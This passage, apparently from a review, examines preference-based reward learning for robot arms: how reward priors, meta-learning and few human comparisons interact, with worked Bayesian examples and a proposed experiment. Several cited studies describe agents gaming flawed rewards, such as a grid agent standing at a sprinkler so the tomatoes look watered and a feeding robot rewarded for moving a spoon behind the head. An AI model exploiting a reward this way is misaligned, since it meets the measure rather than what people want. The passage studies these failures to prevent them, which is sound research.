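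The language model's prior was the strongest of the three on Meta-World in the revised paper, but it was flawed on a simulated walker. It rewarded good posture and, separately, moving at close to 1 metre per second. The speed term gives about 0.0003 when the walker stands still and only 0.01 at a quarter of the target speed, so early in training the walker gains far more reward by perfecting its posture than by starting to walk. The residual model learned more slowly with this prior than with a hand-written one that rewarded only an upright torso.

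### A prior with the wrong sign

Cao and colleagues also reversed the hand-written prior, so that it gave reward for keeping the arm away from the button and leaving the button unpressed. SAC learned nothing useful from this reward alone, but the residual model still reached 100% success.

The likely explanation is that the correction network receives the prior reward $r^0$ as its third input. Suppose the negated prior rises from 0 at the goal to 1 far away. If the network learns the correction $1 - 2r^0$, the total becomes $1 - r^0$, which is highest at the goal. Negating the prior doesn't remove its information about the distance to the button, so the network doesn't have to work out from 39 numbers that this distance matters. It only has to learn that lower values of $r^0$ are better.

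The test therefore provides little evidence about other kinds of mistake, such as a prior that measures the distance to the wrong object, which gives the network no such shortcut. The shortcut may not have been necessary, since the residual model also did well when the prior was a random number. Removing the prior's value from the network's inputs would show how much the recovery depends on that input.

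The number of answers also matters. The standard schedule asks 50 questions every 5,000 steps, or 5,000 over 500,000 steps. The negated prior dominated the total reward for the first 30,000 steps, or about 300 answers. By 50,000 steps, or about 500 answers, the reward model agreed with the artificial labeller on nearly every pair. A few dozen answers could in principle reveal a reversed sign, but Cao and colleagues didn't test the negated prior with so few. Even with the full schedule, the robot learned to unlock a door more slowly with the negated prior than with PEBBLE.

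### A prior that hides the evidence

A wrong prior can also keep the robot away from the behaviour that would reveal the error. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) rebuilt the residual model and tested it on four problems with misleading rewards. In one, an agent on a grid should water every tomato, but the prior also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered.

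The agent heads for the sprinkler and passes three tomatoes on the way. In the comparisons, paths that visit more of those three win, so the correction raises the reward for that part of the grid. The agent then has less reason to go anywhere else, so the tomatoes in the other half of the grid never appear in a comparison. More comparisons don't help, because they all concern the same few squares. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the residual model did well on robot arms because its priors for those tasks led to real progress.

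Their own method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, compares the robot's current behaviour with that of a separate reference policy, which need not be good. It also brings back a squared penalty, but applies it selectively:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\mathcal{D}^+} \big( g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2 \big) + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\mathcal{D}^-} g(\tau_{\text{win}})^2.$$

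$g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a run $\tau$. $\mathcal{D}^+$ contains the pairs that the prior ranks as the person does, and the penalty discourages any correction to them. $\mathcal{D}^-$ contains the other pairs. For these, the penalty covers only the winner $\tau_{\text{win}}$, so the correction with the smallest penalty is to lower the loser's reward. In the window example, this would cut the reward for idle gripping without changing the reward for closing the window. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as answers accumulate.

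This method matched or beat the residual model on all four problems. Adding the new loss to the residual model closed the gap on only one, so the choice of comparisons mattered too. None of the problems involved a robot arm, and each round used between 361 and 6,241 artificial comparisons, so the results don't show that a few dozen answers can repair a bad prior.

### Fewer answers and wrong ones

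With a helpful prior, the residual model needed far fewer answers than the standard schedule provides. Cao and colleagues cut each session from 50 questions to as few as 5, which leaves 500 answers over 500,000 steps, or held sessions every 20,000 steps instead of every 5,000, which leaves 1,250. PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% in both cases, while the residual model stayed at 85% or more with the hand-written and language-model priors. The imitation prior did worse with small sessions, probably because 50 demonstrations cover few of the states a learning robot visits. They also added a prior to Meta-Reward-Net, which improved its results with only 100 answers on a button-pressing task.

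A good prior also limited the damage from wrong answers. These are the final success rates for pressing a button:

| Reward model | Answers drawn from Bradley-Terry probabilities | 10% of answers flipped | 15% of answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Hand-written prior | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Language-model prior | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Imitation prior | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

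The first column uses PEBBLE as the base method and the other two use Meta-Reward-Net, so only the rows are comparable. Random slips do the most harm on close pairs in the first column, while flipped answers can contradict even an obvious choice. The sharp drop between 10% and 15% error is worrying because people can easily make that many mistakes on pairs that look alike.

Five volunteers compared clips of a robot trying to open a window, giving 400 answers per policy, or 20 to 33 minutes of work at three to five seconds each. The residual model, whose prior rewarded bringing the gripper close to the handle, learned faster than PEBBLE and reached a higher success rate. However, the screen also showed each clip's cumulative reward, and the researchers asked volunteers to avoid ties and use this score when they were unsure. Someone teaching a robot at home would have no such score. Cao and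 colleagues say volunteers often preferred the clip with the lower score because it looked less clumsy, so they weren't just copying the score. It would still have helped most on close pairs, where people otherwise have to guess. The comparison between the two methods is fair because both had the same help, but people without the score would probably need more than 400 answers.

### Transfer to a Franka arm

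For the physical trials, Cao and colleagues trained policies in simulation with artificial answers and ran them on a Franka arm without further training. The last task requires the arm to pick up a cube and carry it to a goal.

| Task | Simulated training steps | PEBBLE | Residual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50,000 | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| Reach | 150,000 | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Push | 600,000 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
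| Push | 800,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Pick-and-Reach | 600,000 | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| Pick-and-Reach | 800,000 | 0.0% | 95.0% |

The paper reports 100 trials for each figure, although rates such as 33.3% fit 60 trials better. Either way, the difference on Pick-and-Reach is large. PEBBLE did nearly as well on the easier tasks.

The prior for pushing and picking was again the distance from the gripper to the cube. The artificial labeller's hidden reward had two terms, one of which depended on that same distance, so the prior already captured a useful part of it. At 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps, the labeller would have made 6,000 by step 600,000, which is too many to call few-shot. The trials do show that a prior can make a difficult task learnable and that the resulting policy works on a real arm.

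### A meta-learned reward as the fixed prior

Cao and colleagues didn't test a meta-learned prior, and no published experiment appears to freeze a meta-learned reward and add a correction for a new robot task. FLoRA comes closest, but its frozen reward came from the same task. *CoRe* also adds a learned reward to a designed one, but its feedback comes from a vision-language model.

Freezing Hejna and Sadigh's starting weights would probably work badly. Meta-learned weights can be nearly useless as a reward before adaptation, as they were in the navigation experiments of Xu, Ratner and colleagues. Used as a fixed prior, they could send the robot in the wrong direction from the start. Ordinary pretraining would suit a frozen prior better because it doesn't depend on later adaptation. Another option is to change MAML's inner step so that pretraining fits a small correction for each earlier task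 and optimizes the prior to make those corrections work as well as possible.

A separate correction would also remove the need to restore the pretrained weights before each refit, because the prior's weights would never change. The correction's range would need some care. Hejna and Sadigh's rewards range from −1 to 1, so two moments can differ by as much as 2. A correction with the same range could cancel the strongest of these preferences but not reverse it. If training on the earlier tasks had led the model to score holding a handle at 1 and leaving it alone at −1, no number of answers could make leaving it alone score higher. Doubling the correction's range would fix this, but a few mistaken answers could then do more damage.

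## Whether pretraining pulls the reward toward the old tasks

A reward model that has learned from many tasks to reward contact with objects may go on rewarding contact when a person wants an object left alone. Prior bias is the part of the error in a learned reward that comes from the prior and not from the person's answers. The argument for expecting it goes like this:

1. Pretraining favours rewards that resemble those of the earlier tasks.
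2. A few dozen answers leave much of the new reward undetermined.
3. The prior settles whatever the answers leave undetermined.
4. The learned reward therefore leans toward the earlier tasks.

It follows that pretraining biases the reward toward the old tasks, but the argument doesn't show how large the bias is or whether it is a mistake. Most people would welcome a bias toward handling things gently, for example.

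### Testing the premises

MAML pretraining favours rewards a few gradient steps from the starting point, not the reward at the starting point.

Longer pretraining may narrow that range. Atamuradov (2025), in *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, used MAML to train policies and tracked their success after adaptation. Early on, the policies did better on the held-out families than on the training families. Later, success on the training families kept rising, to a final 21.0%, while success on the held-out families levelled off and then slipped to 13.2%. Success on a new family also seemed to depend on whether training had included a similar one. The robot closed a door in 42% of attempts after training on opening one, but never managed to pull a lever. This small study tested policies rather than reward models, so it only suggests that a reward model might specialise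 in the same way.

A broad prior can weaken the pull toward the old tasks. It still has a best guess, but that guess changes quickly when the answers disagree with it. However, it is hard to know how broad to make the prior. If a program estimates the variance of a reward weight from ten independent tasks, the standard error of the estimate is about 47% of the variance itself (for a Gaussian). With three tasks, it is 100%. Meta-World's hand-picked families are not even independent draws. A very broad prior also saves few answers, so there is little reason to use one.

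How much a few dozen answers settle depends on what they are about. Six good answers can establish a running speed if speed is the only unknown, but sixty answers about where a window should stop don't show how hard the gripper may press. The program can aim its questions at whatever is still uncertain, but if it measures uncertainty by the disagreement between reward networks with the same pretraining, it will miss any mistake they all share. The random questions that Hejna and Sadigh mixed in for their human users give some protection against this.

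The third premise is true of every learning method, including training from scratch. A method that favored no reward function over any other would learn nothing about clips that nobody had compared, because for every reward function that fits the answers and scores such a clip highly, another fits them equally well and gives the clip a low score. Few-shot learning requires some bias, so it makes little sense to object to pretraining just because it introduces one. The bias from pretraining only has to be better than one chosen at random.

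Wang and colleagues give a reason to think pretraining can pull the reward toward the old tasks. They expect people to want some of the same things in many manipulation tasks, such as efficient approaches, no unnecessary motion and stable handling of objects. Their method, PrefO2O, relies on this. It turns each comparison into a vector and penalises differences between the earlier tasks in the mean and spread of these vectors, so that all the tasks share one space of preferences. On a new task, it copies labels from the old comparisons and gives less weight to less certain ones, such as labels for clips unlike anything in the earlier data. This is sensible, but the reward model still starts from its pretrained weights, and the person gives no answers on the new task, so they can't correct the reward if that task is an exception to the shared preferences.

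### How many answers it takes to overturn a prior

A reward with a single feature shows how much the prior's confidence matters. Suppose the reward is a weight $w$ times the amount of contact with a handle, and the prior for $w$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu = 2$ and variance $v$. The person doesn't want the robot to touch the handle. In each of $n$ comparisons, the two clips differ by one unit of contact, and the person picks the clip with less.

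Under the Bradley-Terry model, each of these answers has probability $1/(1+e^w)$. The most probable weight therefore maximises

$$-\frac{(w-\mu)^2}{2v} - n\log(1+e^w).$$

Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\frac{\mu - w}{v} = n\,\frac{e^w}{1+e^w}.$$

The left side is the pull of the prior and the right side is the push of the answers. At $w = 0$, where the model is indifferent to contact, the right side equals $n/2$. Bringing the estimate to zero therefore takes

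$$n = \frac{2\mu}{v}$$

answers, which is 16 if the variance is 0.25 and one if it is 4.

| Unanimous answers against contact | Estimated weight, variance 0.25 | Estimated weight, variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.79 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.23 | −1.33 |
| 8 | 0.67 | −1.96 |
| 16 | 0.00 | −2.57 |

After eight answers, the confident prior still produces a reward for touching the handle, while the broad one produces a firm penalty.

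Wrong answers increase the number of answers needed. At $w = 0$, an answer in favour of contact has an equal and opposite effect to an answer against it, so the person must give 16 more correct answers than wrong ones. If one answer in ten is wrong, this surplus grows by 0.8 per answer on average, and reaching 16 takes about 20 answers. If one in four is wrong, it takes about 32.

The choice of clips matters even more. When the clips differ by $d$ units of contact, the number of answers needed becomes $2\mu/(vd)$. With the narrow prior, four answers are enough if the clips differ by 4 units, but it takes 160 if they differ by only 0.1. Comparisons between clips with the same amount of contact don't help. Clips that differ greatly in the relevant feature are also the easiest for people to judge.

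Hejna and Sadigh's procedure keeps training until the reward model predicts 95% of the answers correctly, rather than balancing the prior against the answers in this way. With only one feature, it would therefore push the weight below zero after a single opposing answer. A full reward model could fit that answer in many other ways, such as giving a higher reward to the faster clip or to the one with the gripper held higher, while leaving the reward for contact almost unchanged. It would then match every answer so far but keep the prior bias in its scores for clips that nobody has compared.

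### A wrong centre

The contact example shows the mildest fault a prior can have, which is to allow the right reward but be centred on a different one. More answers correct this if they concern the feature in question. Cao and colleagues' residual model even recovered from a prior reward with its sign reversed, though only with hundreds of answers.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a limit on what a wrong prior can cost. They study bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses among several actions and sees the reward of each one it takes. In a method called Thompson sampling, the program draws a guess about the average rewards from its current beliefs, then takes the action that looks best under that guess. Suppose the program makes $H$ choices and starts from a wrong prior instead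 of the right one. Its expected total reward then differs by at most

$$2H^2 \varepsilon B,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two actions. The total variation distance $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event.

The bound grows with the square of $H$ because two effects multiply. At each choice, the wrong prior changes the distribution of actions by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average, so over $H$ choices the two histories differ with probability at most $2H\varepsilon$. If they differ, the program can lose up to $HB$. With ten choices, a gap of 1 and priors that differ by 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. If the priors differ by 0.05, the bound rises to 10, which is already the largest possible loss. Simchowitz and colleagues construct cases where the loss is about a quarter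 of the bound, so the square is not just an artefact of the proof.

In the long run, a prior only has to give the truth some probability, which Simchowitz and colleagues call a "grain of truth". They point out that this helps little when a program gets only a few chances, such as a news site with a new visitor. The same is true of a robot that gets only 50 comparisons. Their bound doesn't translate directly into a number of comparisons, though, because their program earns rewards as it learns, while a robot may use a reward learned from 50 comparisons for years.

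One of their experiments bears on the advice to use a broad prior. It had six actions in two groups of three, and rewards within a group tended to rise and fall together. One program used earlier tasks to learn only the average reward of each action. Another also learned how much the rewards varied and which ones varied together. The second did much better and came close to a program that knew the true prior, but it needed about 5,000 earlier tasks. A reward model for a robot arm has far more than six quantities to learn about, and Hejna and Sadigh's had ten task families to learn from.

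### Possibilities that the prior rules out

If a prior gives the right reward zero probability, no number of answers can raise that probability. For example, ANOLE's search can return only tasks in its candidate pool, so any task outside the pool has zero probability.

A reward model can also fail to learn a preference because its inputs leave out the relevant information. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained a simulated robot to feed a person with a spoon. When the reward model's inputs included information about the food, the resulting policy succeeded in 97.3% of attempts. Without that information, success fell to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of attempts without the food information, so the information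 was needed to learn what the person wanted but not to carry out the task. Inputs chosen for earlier tasks can cause the same problem on a new one. Meta-World's 39 input numbers include no measure of noise or force, so a person who dislikes the bang of a door can convey this only through something correlated with it, such as speed.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a wider range of pretraining goals can help. Its method, MetaBFM, adapts policies from observed rewards rather than comparisons. It pretrains on the rewards the researchers supply and many others it generates from learned features of the environment. On a new task, it can either follow rewards as it learned to do with the supplied ones, or fit a vector that describes the new reward and act on that.

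In one test, the only supplied reward was for making a simulated walker walk, and ordinary meta-reinforcement learning failed to adapt to rewards for crouching or walking backward. MetaBFM adapted by fitting a vector, and it kept improving well beyond the two attempts per task it had in training. In another test, MetaBFM learned to reach goals in a quarter of the map that the supplied goals did not cover.

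On Meta-World, however, MetaBFM failed on the five held-out task families after training on the other 45, whichever way it adapted. It did adapt when Grigsby and colleagues gave all 50 environments a new reward for reaching a hidden target, using targets the robot had already come across while exploring. This suggests that it could infer an unfamiliar goal but lacked the skills for an unfamiliar kind of task. If so, the failure is more relevant to methods that keep a fixed policy, such as ANOLE and POEM, than to Hejna and Sadigh's method, which trains a new policy for every task.

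### Misleading features that the old tasks share

The third fault is harder to detect. The earlier tasks may share a coincidental feature, which the reward model may learn instead of the goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of a video game where the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. Robot tasks could easily have the same problem. If the gripper ends up next to the object in every successful clip, closeness to the object predicts success in all of the tasks, whether or not it is part of the goal.

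Tien and colleagues show how good such a reward can look. They trained reward models from scratch on 52,326 artificial comparisons per task, then trained policies on those rewards.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
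| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding recordings, the spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement toward the back of the head instead of closeness to the mouth, so a spoon behind the person's head scored higher than one in the mouth. In the reaching task, good clips happened to have slightly faster joint movements, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Accuracy on new comparisons did not reveal these errors, because the new clips showed the same kinds of behaviour as the old ones.

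None of these models had seen earlier tasks, so prior bias did not cause their errors. The errors show that even a large number of answers doesn't protect a model when the clips all share the same coincidence. Hejna and Sadigh's pretraining clips came mostly from scripted policies, which tend to do things the same way every time.

The parallel is limited for two reasons. First, Tien and colleagues collected all their comparisons before training the policy. In the usual loop, the person would soon see a clip of the spoon behind the head and could object. Second, their itch-scratching task is an argument for pretraining. The reward model failed there even with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant inputs, but it did far better when given a ready-made signal for a successful scratch. A model that had learned such a signal from other tasks would have a large advantage.

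One way to separate a cause from a coincidence is to ask for it. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, the method, called ReCouPLe, attaches a short reason to each answer, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and a second network turns each clip into a vector $\phi$ of the same length. The program splits the clip's vector into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

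$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

The clip's reward is the inner product of $\phi$ with a vector for the task description, so it splits into two parts as well, $r_\parallel$ and $r_\perp$. The stricter version of the method minimises

$$L_{\text{CE}}(r_\parallel) + \lambda\big(r_\perp(A) - r_\perp(B)\big)^2,$$

plus a term that stops the reason from taking over the whole reward. The first term makes the stated reason account for the choice between clips $A$ and $B$. The second discourages everything else, including colour, from doing so.

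The main experiment used four tasks in which an arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for two of the tasks and always blue for the other two. The researchers then swapped the colours. These are the accuracies for picking up the larger cube, judged from camera images:

| Training tasks | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 16.7% | 70.7% |
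| Four | 53.3% | 96.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model without reasons was mostly judging by colour when trained on two tasks. Training on four tasks helped, which supports using varied pretraining data, but the model still did little better than guessing. In a version that used measured positions instead of images, more answers barely improved the models without reasons, but ReCouPLe went from 82.0% with 1,000 answers per task to 91.3% with 2,000. It also did fairly well, at 78.3%, when only a quarter of the answers came with a reason.

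Transfer to a new task was less impressive. On the held-out pick-and-place task in Meta-World, ReCouPLe ranked 66.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 54.7% without reasons. A program wrote all the reasons, and they were always relevant. People would give less tidy reasons, and they can't always say why they dislike a clip.

### The door that PEBBLE slammed

Hejna and Sadigh's door-closing trial with a person gives the most direct hint that a meta-learned prior can hinder a robot arm. PEBBLE made some progress in that trial without pretraining. Hejna and Sadigh think this is because an arm can close a door by slamming into it, while their prior encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first. They call this over-regularisation, meaning the prior constrained the reward too much.

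Their explanation is plausible. The pretraining tasks included opening a door, which an arm can't do by ramming it, so a reward model could well have learned that handles matter. But the evidence is thin, with only two policies per method and no run with a weaker prior for comparison. PEBBLE may have made progress simply because closing a door is easy. The prior also didn't keep the arm from closing the door. A sample question from the middle of training shows the door fully closed in the meta-learned model's run and only partly closed in PEBBLE's.

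It is also unclear whether anyone would want the robot to slam the door. Meta-World counts a door as closed regardless of how it was closed, and Hejna and Sadigh counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the benchmark's reward. If the expert had preferred a gentle close to a faster slam, the trial could have recorded that as a mistake. At home, a slammed door can break a latch, wake a child or catch someone's fingers. Most people would probably want the robot to use the handle, but someone carrying a heavy box may prefer a quick shove. The preferences that Wang and colleagues expect tasks to share don't determine which is better, because stable handling favours the handle and avoiding unnecessary motion favours the shove.

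The prior favors closing the door by the handle, so a person who prefers the handle has to answer fewer questions, but for a person who prefers a shove the prior is biased. Comparing the two ways of closing the door would help a great deal, but the robot has to produce a shove first, and a policy rewarded for using the handle may never do so. A hindsight prior wouldn't help, because it assumes that people judge by the moments that best predict what follows, and the door ends up shut either way.

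Hejna and Sadigh more broadly expect training from scratch to work better when a new task is very different from the pretraining tasks. This remains a prediction, because most of their test tasks closely resembled a pretraining task.

### A test with two pretraining sets

The way to isolate prior bias is to give the same answers to reward models with different pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with language models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They looked at how reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma, scored single words as replies to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

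Among ten leading reward models, those based on Llama ranked words about achievement higher, while those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The base language models already differed this way before reward training. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both families, using the same data and settings for each, and found the difference "surprisingly durable" across different sources and amounts of data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also reports that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, whichever preference data they trained on.

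These results support the argument, with some reservations. Llama and Gemma differ in design as well as in training data, and learning to predict text is not the same as learning rewards from earlier tasks. The preference data also probably contained little about whether love is greater than freedom, so the prior should have the most influence on a question like that. The effect could be much smaller where the answers are informative.

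A robot experiment could control all of this:

1. Choose two pretraining sets from Meta-World's 50 families. In one, the arm mostly has to hold things, as in opening a door. In the other, it mostly pushes them, as in pressing a button. Match the sets in size, number of labels and difficulty.
2. Record a fixed collection of door-closing clips that includes gentle closes by the handle, shoves, slams and failures.
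3. Ask one person who wants the handle used and another who wants a quick shove to compare the same pairs.
4. Give each person's answers, in the same order, to a model from each pretraining set and to a model with random starting weights. Repeat this with budgets from zero to several hundred answers and with many random seeds.
5. Test every model on new pairs that set a close by the handle against a shove, then train policies on the learned rewards.

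The two pretrained models differ only in their pretraining, so any consistent difference in their results would have to come from it. Testing with two people separates bias from generally poor pretraining. If pretraining biases the reward toward the old tasks, a model pretrained on the holding set should need fewer answers for the person who wants the handle and more for the person who wants the shove. If it did worse for both, the pretraining would be poor in general.

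The most useful number would be the budget at which training from scratch overtakes each pretrained model. A rough calculation shows what this depends on. Treat each answer as a noisy measurement of one reward weight, with noise variance $s^2$. After $n$ answers, an estimate without a prior has a mean squared error of $s^2/n$. A prior with variance $v$ reduces the noise, but it adds an error if its centre is a distance $b$ from the right weight. The two mean squared errors are equal when

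$$n = \frac{s^2}{b^2 - 2v}.$$

For comparisons between clips that differ by one unit, $s^2$ is about 4 when the weight is near zero. If the prior's variance is 0.25, training from scratch does better than using the prior after 8 answers when the prior's centre is off by 1, and after about 29 when it is off by 0.8. If the centre is off by 0.7 or less, $b^2$ is smaller than $2v$ and training from scratch never does better on average. A prior with the wrong centre can therefore still help, as long as its variance isn't much too small.

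A real reward model has thousands of weights, and its prior may be right about most of them and badly wrong about one. The model could then stay more accurate on average than one trained from scratch for thousands of answers, while still getting the handle wrong. The test therefore needs pairs that differ in how the arm closes the door, as well as a random sample of clips.

How the gap between the two pretrained models changes would also help identify the fault. If it shrinks steadily as answers accumulate, the prior probably had the wrong centre. If it levels off, the researchers could add comparisons that separate events likely to occur together, such as clips in which the gripper touches the handle but the door stays open. If the gap then closes, the cause was probably a misleading feature. If it remains, that suggests the model can't represent what the person wants, or that pretraining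 has made it very hard to learn.

At three to five seconds per answer, each person would need only 25 to 42 minutes to make 500 comparisons, and every model could reuse them. A second round would have to let each robot generate its own clips, because a fixed collection guarantees that the person sees a shove, while a robot strongly biased toward handles might never produce one.
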